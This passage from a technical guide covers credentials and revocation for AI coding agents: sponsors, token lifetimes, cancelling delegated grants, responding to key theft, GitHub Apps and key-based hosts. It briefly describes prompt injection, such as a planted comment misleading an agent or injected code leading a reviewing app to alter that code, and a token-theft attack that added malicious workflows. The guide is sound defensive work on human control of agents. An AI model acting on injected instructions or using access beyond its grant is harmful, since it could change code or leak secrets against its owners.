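The sponsor isn't always the person who gave the agent its task. If a trainee asks Ana's coding agent to rewrite the pricing function, the trainee chose the task, but Ana chose the agent's permissions and decided to keep it running. The log should record both people, because the remedy may be clearer instructions from the trainee or narrower access set by Ana. If Eve planted a comment that misled the agent, the session log may show that too, but Ana would still have to explain why an agent that reads strangers' comments could change prices.

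Naming a sponsor also doesn't show that anyone supervised the agent. Separate keys would have distinguished Manji's approvals from his agent's, but they could not have shown whether he read a change before approving it.

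## Ending access and responding to a stolen key

At 10:30, Ana sees in the log that the planning agent is reading issues unrelated to its task, and she wants to stop it. Her grant to the agent runs until 11:00. Whether she can end the grant early depends on how the host checks grants.

A server can verify a signed token without contacting anyone, so verification is fast and robust. But the token doesn't change when Ana decides to end access, so a server that checks only the token will accept it until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in this case "extremely hard or even impossible". To refuse the token earlier, the server needs newer information from elsewhere, over a connection that can fail.

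### Ways to withdraw a token

The simplest way to end access is to issue tokens that expire quickly and then refuse to renew them. Kasselman and colleagues treat this as an alternative to revocation. With a revocation list, each server regularly downloads the names of cancelled tokens. With an online check, the server queries the issuer when a token arrives. With a pushed signal, the issuer notifies every server as soon as somebody cancels a token.

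| | Delay after Ana cancels | Load | If the connection to the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Up to the token's remaining life | One renewal per agent per lifetime | Tokens work until they expire, then honest agents stop too |
| Revocation list | Until the next download | One download per server per interval | The server relies on an old list or refuses everyone |
| Online check | Almost none | One lookup per request | The server accepts unchecked tokens or refuses everyone |
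| Pushed signal | Usually seconds | One message per server per cancellation | The cancelled token works until the message arrives or the token expires |

Online checks end access fastest but create the most traffic. If 1,000 agents each send one request a second, the issuer must answer 3.6 million lookups an hour. During an outage, a code host could reasonably keep serving public files but refuse pushes, since a wrongly accepted push does more harm than a delayed one.

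*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, by Deochake (2026), proposes a method that works without a connection to the issuer. A parent agent signs a short "heartbeat" every 10 seconds, and its helpers attach a recent one to each request. The server accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, using only its clock and the parent's public key. When someone stops the parent, its helpers lose access within about 40 seconds, even if the server receives no cancellation message. By comparison, a one-hour token could keep working for the full hour if servers don't check whether it has been cancelled.

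Requiring heartbeats can also stop honest agents. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of the heartbeats caused servers to refuse a tolerable 0.15% of legitimate requests. But if Ana's planning agent sent the heartbeats from her laptop, closing the lid would stop the coding and testing agents. A thief who stole the key that signs the heartbeats could keep producing them, so the server would still need a message revoking that key.

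A code host has to be online anyway, so it can keep the list of cancelled grants itself. It should check that list on every request and give grants short lifetimes as a backup.

### Why a delivered cancellation may not work

A large host has many servers, and some may keep their own copies of permissions. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a cancellation reaches only some of them. They set up eight gateways, servers that check agents' calls before passing them to tools. Two receivers each sent cancellations to four of the gateways. They then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways.

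That receiver acknowledged the cancellation and stored it, so the issuer had good reason to think it had worked. Its four gateways still accepted all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every call. The 50% failure rate comes from how the experiment divided the calls and doesn't measure how often such faults occur. But the experiment does show that receipt of the message is the wrong measure of whether a cancellation worked. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed the change and a separate check finds no new effects, such as files written after the cancellation.

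Work that has already started is harder to stop. If the coding agent has pushed a commit, an automated test may be waiting to run, and the host may be set to merge the change when the test passes. Neither job needs the agent's token any more. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a scheduled action still went through in two test runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the original permission. It was blocked in two runs that also checked the permission when the action was due to run. These were small software tests without real services, but they support the idea that a host should check the permission again before a delayed job changes anything.

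### How much a stolen token exposes

If a thief copies a bearer token at a random moment in its life, on average half that life is left. The table is calculated for a thief who sends 10 requests a second and for 1,000 agents that renew their tokens at evenly spread times, just as the old ones expire.

| | 60-minute token | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
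| Requests the thief can make in that time | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that less than a minute is left | 1.7% | 10% |
| Renewals an hour for 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Agents without a valid token after a 5-minute issuer outage | About 83 | 500 |

Six thousand renewals an hour is fewer than two a second, so the extra load is small. The bigger drawback is that a short outage stops many more agents. Clock differences also add a little exposure. An earlier UCAN specification, by Zelenka and colleagues, recommends a 60-second allowance, which would raise the averages to 31 and 6 minutes.

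The averages also apply only to a thief who steals one token and leaves. Malware that stays on the coding agent's machine can copy each new token, no matter how quickly the token expires.

Requiring the agent to request a new token after a fixed number of calls also limits the damage. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent making 100 calls a second after its access was revoked. A 60-second token allowed 6,000 unauthorized calls, and a pushed cancellation that took 5 seconds to arrive allowed 500. A limit of 50 calls allowed 50, and a faster agent would only have reached the limit sooner. The limit applies to each token separately, so a thief with several tokens can make that many calls with each one.

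#### An attack that takes a minute

None of these limits would reliably have stopped wfx-loot. Bailey reports that the attacker needed only about a minute per repository. A token stolen at a random moment would last at least another minute 98% of the time if it had a 60-minute life, and 90% of the time if it had a 10-minute life. A call limit would have to be extremely tight, because adding one malicious workflow takes only a few requests. Instant revocation would also come too late, because somebody has to notice the theft first.

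The host has to block such an attack before the script runs. Requiring proof of possession would stop a thief who had only the token. If the thief also had the key, the host could still refuse any change the agent made to a workflow file, and withhold secrets from new or changed workflows until a person approved them. StepSecurity found that the attacker pushed the script directly to default branches, which mandatory review would prevent. The rule on secrets would still be needed for scripts on other branches.

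### Cancelling the planning agent's grant

When Ana cancels the planning agent's grant at 10:30, the host adds that grant to its list of cancelled grants, and the planning agent's next request fails. The coding and testing agents' next requests also fail, although their own grants run until 10:40 and 10:35 respectively, because each agent has to present a chain that begins with Ana's grant to the planning agent.

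Ana doesn't need to know which helpers exist. If she cancelled only the planning agent's grant to the coding agent, the coding and testing agents would stop and the planning agent could continue.

With OAuth token exchange, the coding agent may hold a separate token that doesn't contain the earlier grants. The authorization server then has to record which token came from which and cancel them all.

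#### Agents with more than one source of permission

Suppose Ana's colleague Ben has also given the testing agent a grant, for a different task. Cancelling Ana's chain shouldn't stop the agent's work for Ben. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right set of agents to cut off. If *G* is the network of grants and *e* is the cancelled grant, the set is:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
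```

Here, *reach* means every agent that a valid chain connects to an owner. The formula selects the agents that had a valid chain before the cancellation but none afterwards. The testing agent still has Ben's grant, so it isn't in the set.

A simpler program might cancel everything below the planning agent. When the researchers replayed 500 runs of agents built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit, this approach wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases. A company that cancels only the agents on its own list can make the opposite mistake and miss a helper at another company.

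If Ana and Ben both cancel, a program that considers each cancellation separately would never cut off the testing agent, because each cancellation alone leaves the other person's grant in place. A host that requires a complete chain with every request avoids these problems, because it checks only the chain sent with that request. If only Ana cancels, the testing agent can keep using Ben's grant for Ben's task, but the host must not let it use that grant to finish Ana's.

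### Four reasons to end access

| | What to cancel | Permissions already passed on | Past signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task ends | The grants for that task | They end too | Still trustworthy |
| A token leaks | That token | Cancel any made from it, then reissue the ones still needed | Still trustworthy |
| A private key leaks | The key and every grant made to it | Cancel every grant the key signed | Trustworthy only with proof that they predate the theft |
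| A sponsor leaves | The sponsor's grants, and the agent if nobody takes over | They end unless a new sponsor replaces them | Still trustworthy |

To end a grant when its task ends, the host needs a reliable sign that the task is over. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested PORTICO, a system that withdraws a temporary permission when a trusted event occurs, such as a passing test. PORTICO rejected all 10 later attempts to reuse permissions, while a comparison system that gave the same permissions but never withdrew them accepted all 10. Under PORTICO, an agent can't restore a permission by claiming to still need it. For issue 418, the host should use its own record of the merge as the trigger, not a message from the agent.

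**If a token leaks**, the private key is still safe, so the agent can keep it and receive a new token. The service's operator can often act faster than the people whose tokens leaked. In September 2025, PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, cancelled all the affected tokens after attackers changed workflows to steal publishing tokens. It also emailed the projects' maintainers (PyPI, 2025). The attackers don't appear to have used any of the tokens on PyPI.

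When a private key leaks, the host has to reject every chain of grants that passes through it, because the thief may already have used it to sign a grant to a key of their own. This also cuts off legitimate agents whose permissions came through that key. If the coding agent's key leaks, for example, the testing agent needs a new grant from the planning agent.

**A sponsor leaves.** If Ana's access ends on her last day, every chain that begins with her grant fails, perhaps in the middle of a release. Ben should take over as sponsor and sign new grants before the host cancels Ana's. The coding and testing agents can keep their keys if Ana never had access to those keys, but the planning agent's key was on her laptop, so the team should replace it.

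### Which old signatures to trust

After a key is stolen, the team can't trust the dates on signatures made with it. The thief can sign a commit today, date it to last March, and still produce a valid signature. The team needs independent evidence that a signature existed before the theft.

The host's log can supply this if it records when each signature arrived and nobody can secretly change it. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident and timestamped. Suppose Ana knows the coding agent's key was safe until noon on Tuesday and blocks it at noon on Thursday. She can trust signatures that the log recorded before noon on Tuesday. She has to review those from the next two days, which may include the agent's work and the thief's. She should reject any that first appear in the log after she blocked the key, whatever date they carry.

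If she can't tell when the theft happened, the doubtful period starts when the key was created. Replacing keys every month would limit that period to about a month. The host should mark the old public key as compromised but not delete it.

### What to do when a key leaks

Suppose Ana learns that somebody has copied the coding agent's private key. She should act in this order:

1. **Block the key.** The host refuses new requests signed with it and closes any SSH connections it opened. Ana's own account and the other agents' keys stay active.
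2. **Cancel the grants.** This includes grants made to the key and grants signed with it.
3. **Stop waiting work.** Ana cancels queued workflows and automatic merges that the key started.
4. **Save the evidence.** She copies the host's log, the workflow logs and the agent's session before anyone cleans the machine.
5. **Find out what the thief did.** She reviews every action by the key since it was last known to be safe, and searches for changes to workflow files under any name. GitHub has seen attackers label malicious commits as the work of its update bot, Dependabot.
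6. **Remove what the thief added.** This includes new keys, workflows and cloud credentials. She then replaces every secret the key could have reached.
7. **Restore the agent.** She fixes the leak, creates a new key on a clean machine and issues new grants, no wider than the task needs.
8. **Tell the people affected.** Other teams may need to replace secrets or check code they copied from acme/shop.

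The first three steps should take minutes, so Ana needs to know in advance where the controls are and who can use them when she is away. Step 6 must come before step 7, or the thief may use a planted credential to steal the new key.

### A drill for cutting off one agent

Ana can test the procedure on a copy of the repository. Each of her three agents reads a harmless file once a second and writes a line to its own test branch once a minute. She then blocks the testing agent's key and records the time.

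The main result is the delay between her action and the last request the host accepts from that agent. If she blocks the key at 14:00:00 and the host accepts the last request at 14:00:07, the delay is seven seconds. She should set a limit beforehand, such as 30 seconds, and also check that no new commits appear on the agent's branch after the cutoff. The host should keep accepting all requests from the planning and coding agents. If they are cut off too, they probably still share a credential with the testing agent.

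In a second round, Ana restores the testing agent and cancels the planning agent's grant, which should stop all three. Deochake ran a similar test with 49 agents arranged in four levels. After he stopped the agent at the top, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, below the calculated limit of 20 seconds.

The drill should also cover failures that a simple test would miss. Ana can send requests through each of the host's servers, interrupt the connection that carries cancellations, and leave a job in the queue when she blocks the key. If a server doesn't report back, she should record its result as unknown and repeat the test, because that server may never have received the cancellation.

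## Moving a code host from borrowed keys to agent identities

Ana's drill works only if the code host can tell her three agents apart, and acme/shop is on GitHub, which she doesn't control. She can register each agent as an app, using features GitHub already offers. She can wait for GitHub to accept identities that acme issues itself (federation). Or she can move the repository to a host where every account is a key pair.

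### One GitHub App per agent

A GitHub App has its own name, permissions and private key. If Ana registers one for the coding agent, it gets access in three steps:

1. The agent's signing program writes a short statement containing the app's ID, the current time and an expiry time at most ten minutes away. It signs the statement with the app's private key.
2. GitHub checks the signature against the app's public key and returns an installation token, which covers the repositories where an administrator has installed the app.
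3. The agent sends this token with each request. It lasts an hour, after which the signing program signs a new statement to get another.

The app therefore proves that it holds its key only about once an hour, and the agent uses an ordinary bearer token for the requests in between. An attack as fast as wfx-loot would take only a small part of that hour.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a new format for these tokens. Each one is now a statement, signed by GitHub, that identifies the app and the installation. It is still a bearer token. Although it looks like a capability token, client software can't validate the signature and mustn't rely on the contents.

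With three apps, each agent has its own name, permissions and off switch. CodeCrew's *GitHub App for AI coding agents*, a page about an add-on for GitHub's command line, shows a pull request that one app wrote and another reviewed. Both names end in `[bot]`, so readers can see that neither is a person. If acme's organization owns the apps, though, GitHub lists acme as the owner, not Ana, so the team has to keep its own list of sponsors.

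Apps support only weak delegation. The signing program can request a token that covers fewer repositories or permissions than the app has, which GitHub (2024) calls a scoped token. The program could use one to give a helper read-only access, but the helper's actions would appear under the app's name. An agent that holds only the token can't use it to create a narrower one.

GitHub counts an approval toward a required review only if the reviewer has write access. CodeCrew's reviewing app can read code but not push it, so by default its approval doesn't count. A team can give the app write access, but then a prompt injection in the code under review could lead the app to change that code. Treating the app's review as advice and requiring a person's approval is safer.

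#### What many apps cost

CodeCrew creates an app with one command and a confirmation in the browser, but the rest of the migration takes more work. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes how an agent platform added apps as an alternative to personal tokens. The team no longer had to replace a token every month, but it needed an organization administrator to create and install the app, and a secrets manager to hold the private key.

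The larger team with 20 configured agents would have 20 apps, each with its own permissions and at least one private key. GitHub allows 25 keys per app, so the team could instead register one app and give each agent a different key. The agents would then again share one name and one set of permissions, because every key authenticates the same app. GitHub recommends multiple keys for replacing an old key without interruption and advises against sharing them among several parties.

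Replacing a key can also break an app. The developers of Review Board, a code review tool, found that when an administrator generated a new key and revoked the old one, every installation of the app stopped working. The only remedy was to recreate the app. Review Board's *Allow replacing a GitHub App's private key* (2026) proposed a way to store the new key instead. Ana should add the new key, confirm that the agent can use it, and only then delete the old one.

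Since October 2026, GitHub has let a repository administrator add an app the organization has already approved to another repository without asking an organization owner. According to GitHub, an owner still has to approve organization-level permissions and the permissions to administer or create repositories. A new permission, `installation_repositories:write`, lets software control which repositories each app can access. Ana should not give her agents that permission, because an agent that had it for acme/payments could give any other app installed in the organization access to that repository.

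#### Access to the language model

An agent may need a second credential to call the language model it runs on. Agents built with GitHub's Copilot toolkit used to need a signed-in user for this, even if they reached the code through an app. Server-to-server authentication, in public preview since October 27, 2026, removes that requirement. An organization grants the app the `Copilot Requests` permission, and the agent passes the app's installation token to the toolkit.

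GitHub bills the organization and identifies the app in its usage reports. An owner can stop the app by suspending or uninstalling it. If Ana leaves acme, the agents can keep calling the model without her account. However, a thief who steals the same kind of hour-long bearer token can now also run up charges for model use, up to the organization's spending limit.

### Federation

With a GitHub App, acme must still store a private key that works until somebody deletes it. Federation would remove the need for that key. The coding agent would present a short-lived credential from acme's own issuer that identifies it as `spiffe://acme.example/agents/coding`. The host would check the issuer's signature, look up a rule that connects this name to the agent's account and return a token. The larger team could then manage one connection to its issuer instead of 20 stored keys.

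GitHub has been considering something similar for a while. An undated item on its public roadmap, *Azure AD (AAD) Service Principal Support for GHEC EMUs (Preview)*, describes a plan to let some large customers use program identities from Microsoft's sign-in service as credentials for GitHub Apps. On October 13, 2026, GitHub said it had redesigned the page for managing app credentials ahead of its "planned workload federation features". Those features appear not to have launched by early December.

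GitHub already lets people use one kind of credential issued elsewhere. An organization can require its members to use SSH certificates it has issued instead of their own SSH keys or personal tokens. But GitHub (2023) exempts approved apps, which use tokens.

GitHub also does federation in the other direction. A workflow in GitHub Actions can get an identity from GitHub and use it to sign in to a cloud service, so the repository doesn't have to store a cloud password. The identity used to contain only names, such as `repo:acme/shop`. If acme gave up its name and a stranger registered it, the stranger could create a repository called `shop` and might get into acme's cloud account. GitHub (2026) has since added permanent ID numbers, and repositories created after June 18, 2026, use them automatically. A code host that accepts outside identities will need the same protection against recycled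 names.

Federation also concentrates risk. Anyone who controls acme's issuer can impersonate any of acme's agents, and anyone who can edit the host's rules can give their own agent access, much as the wfx-loot attacker did in Azure. The rules therefore belong in Ana's inventory along with the tokens.

#### The standards work

A host and a company's issuer have to agree on the format of the credentials and how to check them. Kasselman and colleagues published the first version of their IETF draft on this in March 2026. Its four authors worked for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by version 03 in July.

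The WIMSE working group then adopted the draft and renamed it `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The status page for the old draft by Kasselman and colleagues says "Expired & archived", but the group is continuing the work under the new name. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text. The July version was meant to become an informational document, which explains how to use existing standards rather than setting a new one.

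The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further from a finished result. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorized with existing standards, but the project was still at the planning stage in November 2026. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on February 5, 2026, and asked for comments by April 2. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on November 10. NIST has since published a summary of the responses. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means AI), invites further comments on a rolling basis.

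Neither effort has produced anything Ana can install yet, but when she chooses a supplier, she can ask whether its agents will support the formats in the WIMSE draft.

### Hosts built on keys

Gitlawb has used cryptographic keys for identity from the start. Every user, agent and server on its network has an Ed25519 key pair and no password, and the public key, written in the did:key format, is the account name. Anyone can run a server, called a node, and the nodes copy repositories from each other so that the code survives if one goes down.

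An agent signs each write, such as a push or a new pull request, using the HTTP signature standard. Gitlawb also produces a "ref certificate", a signed record of a change to a branch, which other nodes and auditors can use. To delegate permissions, it issues UCAN tokens with capabilities such as `git:push` and `issue:create`.

This design is close to the full proposal for agent identities, but in mid-2026 the delegation part was missing in practice. Gitlawb's *Security Policy* explains that a node checks a UCAN's structure but doesn't follow the chain of grants, so any registered agent with a valid signature can push. Its README describes UCAN as a token for "future capability-based workflows". The documents from that time describe no operation in which a node checks a request against the permissions in a UCAN.

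The README says in one passage that the owner's signature controls pushes, but lists write authorization as incomplete in another. This is because the node checks for the owner only when the branch is protected. If Ana moved acme/shop to Gitlawb and left `fix-418` unprotected, Eve could register a key and push to the branch. If Ana protected it, only her key would work, so the coding agent would still need to borrow that key to push its repair.

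Gitlawb acknowledges several other gaps. Nobody can cancel a UCAN before it expires, which by default takes 30 days. The node operator can delete a stolen identity from the node's own database, but only by hand. Gitlawb also doesn't enforce access restrictions on private repositories, so a team shouldn't put private code or secrets on a public node. Gitlawb planned to fix these problems in version 0.2, and its roadmap prioritizes checking owners and UCAN permissions.

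#### Use and the crypto-token

Gitlawb describes its network as "live early infrastructure", and its README gives no number of users or active repositories. Each node publishes statistics, but a count of identities would be a poor measure of use because key pairs are easy to create. Public nodes require the answer to a short arithmetic, algebra or number-sequence puzzle before someone can register or create a repository. The puzzle, which Gitlawb's own software solves automatically, slows mass registration but doesn't show that different people control the accounts.

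Gitlawb also has a crypto-token, $GITLAWB. Under an optional scheme, node operators deposit tokens and receive a share of the network's fees. In April 2026, the scheme was off by default and paused until an external audit. Gitlawb had found and fixed a bug that could leave rewards stranded during an internal review that month, according to its code page for the scheme.

The signatures work without the token, so its price doesn't affect whether they are sound. A deposit may give an operator a reason to keep a node running, but it can't show that an agent had permission to push. Token holders also gain if the network appears popular, which is a reason to check claims about its growth against independent figures.

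Radicle, an earlier peer-to-peer system built on keys, handles write access differently from a central host. Contributors push to their own part of a repository, so a stranger can push without touching the maintainers' branches. Only the repository's chosen delegates can change the document that defines its identity. This design suits open projects where anyone may offer a change, but it doesn't by itself limit an agent's permission to a single task.

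### Whether service accounts are enough

Companies have given programs their own accounts for decades. An ordinary service account with a narrow, short-lived token might already provide most of the expected benefits of agent keys, with much less work.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based on comments about the concept paper, supports this view. In it, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents are repeating old mistakes, such as shared credentials and far too broad access, and they think existing standards already provide the essentials for fixing them. GitLost, the leaked screenshots and the CapScope experiment also support it, since in each case the remedy was narrower permissions, which don't require the agents to sign anything.

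A GitHub App is a kind of service account, so the comparison for Ana looks like this:

| | Separate tokens on Ana's account | One app per agent | Signed requests and delegable grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | Ana | The agent | The agent |
| Narrowest write access, before branch rules | One repository | One repository | One branch |
| Stopping one agent | Revoke its token | Suspend its app | Block its key |
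| How long a stolen token works | Until it expires, perhaps months | Up to an hour | Useless without the private key |
| Adding a helper with its own identity | Not possible | Somebody registers another app | The parent agent signs a grant to the helper's key |

The largest gain comes from moving from the first column to the second. For acme's three agents, which work for one company on one host, the objection is mostly right.

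It is weaker on theft. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves point out that a bearer token carries no proof of possession, and they recommend DPoP. A service account can use DPoP too if the host supports it, so a host could improve service accounts by adding proof of possession without adopting capability tokens or decentralised identifiers.

Delegation is harder to imitate with registered apps. If the planning agent creates a new helper for each of 500 tasks a day, nobody will register 500 apps. The helpers will share one account, so the log won't show which helper did what. Signed grants avoid this problem and also cover helpers from other companies.

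Somebody also has to narrow the permissions, and BlueFlag's figures on administrator permissions suggest that many teams haven't. A capability token can be just as broad, so the permissions are worth checking under either scheme.

### An order for the migration

Each stage in the table can go ahead without the later ones. The times are rough estimates for a team with three agents, like acme's.

| Stage | Test before moving on | Cost |
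|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | After Ana revokes the old token, only the agents on her list stop | An afternoon |
| 2. Separate accounts | Each agent comments under its own name, and can do nothing once Ana removes its credential | A day or two, plus an administrator's time |
| 3. Short-lived tokens | A saved copy of a token fails after 61 minutes, and a two-hour job still finishes | A few days to set up the signing program and protect its keys |
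| 4. Signed requests | The host rejects a changed request, a repeated one and one with only a bearer token | Months of work for the host, and new software for every agent |
| 5. Delegation | The host rejects a grant wider than its parent, and cancelling the parent stops the helper | Chain checks, shared call counters and people who can maintain them |

Revoking the classic token tests whether Ana's inventory is complete. If a nightly sales report also fails, it was using a copy of the token that she missed. She should revoke the token at a quiet time, with a separate fine-grained token ready for each agent, and should not restore the old token's access for convenience.

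She can then move the agents one at a time. The planning agent is a good first choice because it only needs to read code and comment on issues, so a mistake in its permissions won't damage the repository. It runs on her laptop, where her own login is still available. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with access to a local user account can impersonate that user, and they suggest running it in a locked-down container. The second test therefore removes the agent's credential and checks whether it can still post a comment, which would mean it is using Ana's login.

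On GitHub, the second and third stages happen at the same time, because an app's installation tokens last only an hour. The long job in the third test checks that the signing program renews the token before it expires. A program that requests only one token, at the start, would pass every short test and then fail during a large refactoring.

**A small project can reasonably stop after the third stage.** By then its agents have separate names and permissions and can be disabled separately, and forgotten copies of tokens soon expire. A volunteer with one agent and a public repository could stop even earlier, with a fine-grained token that expires. According to CodeCrew, new users don't need separate apps on the first day. The log won't distinguish the volunteer's work from the agent's, but that may be acceptable if nobody else relies on the log.

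Most teams can't complete the fourth stage alone, because the host has to check the signatures. A host that introduces signatures will have to accept unsigned requests for a while, or every old program will break at once. Gitlawb is doing this with messages between its nodes. By default, a node checks any signature it receives but also accepts unsigned messages. An attacker can leave the signature out, so the change adds little protection until the operator turns on the setting that makes signatures mandatory. A code host should count the unsigned requests it still receives, tell their senders and set a date to start refusing them. It could begin by refusing unsigned requests that could do the most harm, such as merges and changes to workflow files.

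The fifth stage makes sense for a host whose customers' agents create many helpers or work with agents from other companies. It should start with read-only grants on a test repository. If the chain check has a fault like Gitlawb's, an outsider could then read some test files but not push to `main`.
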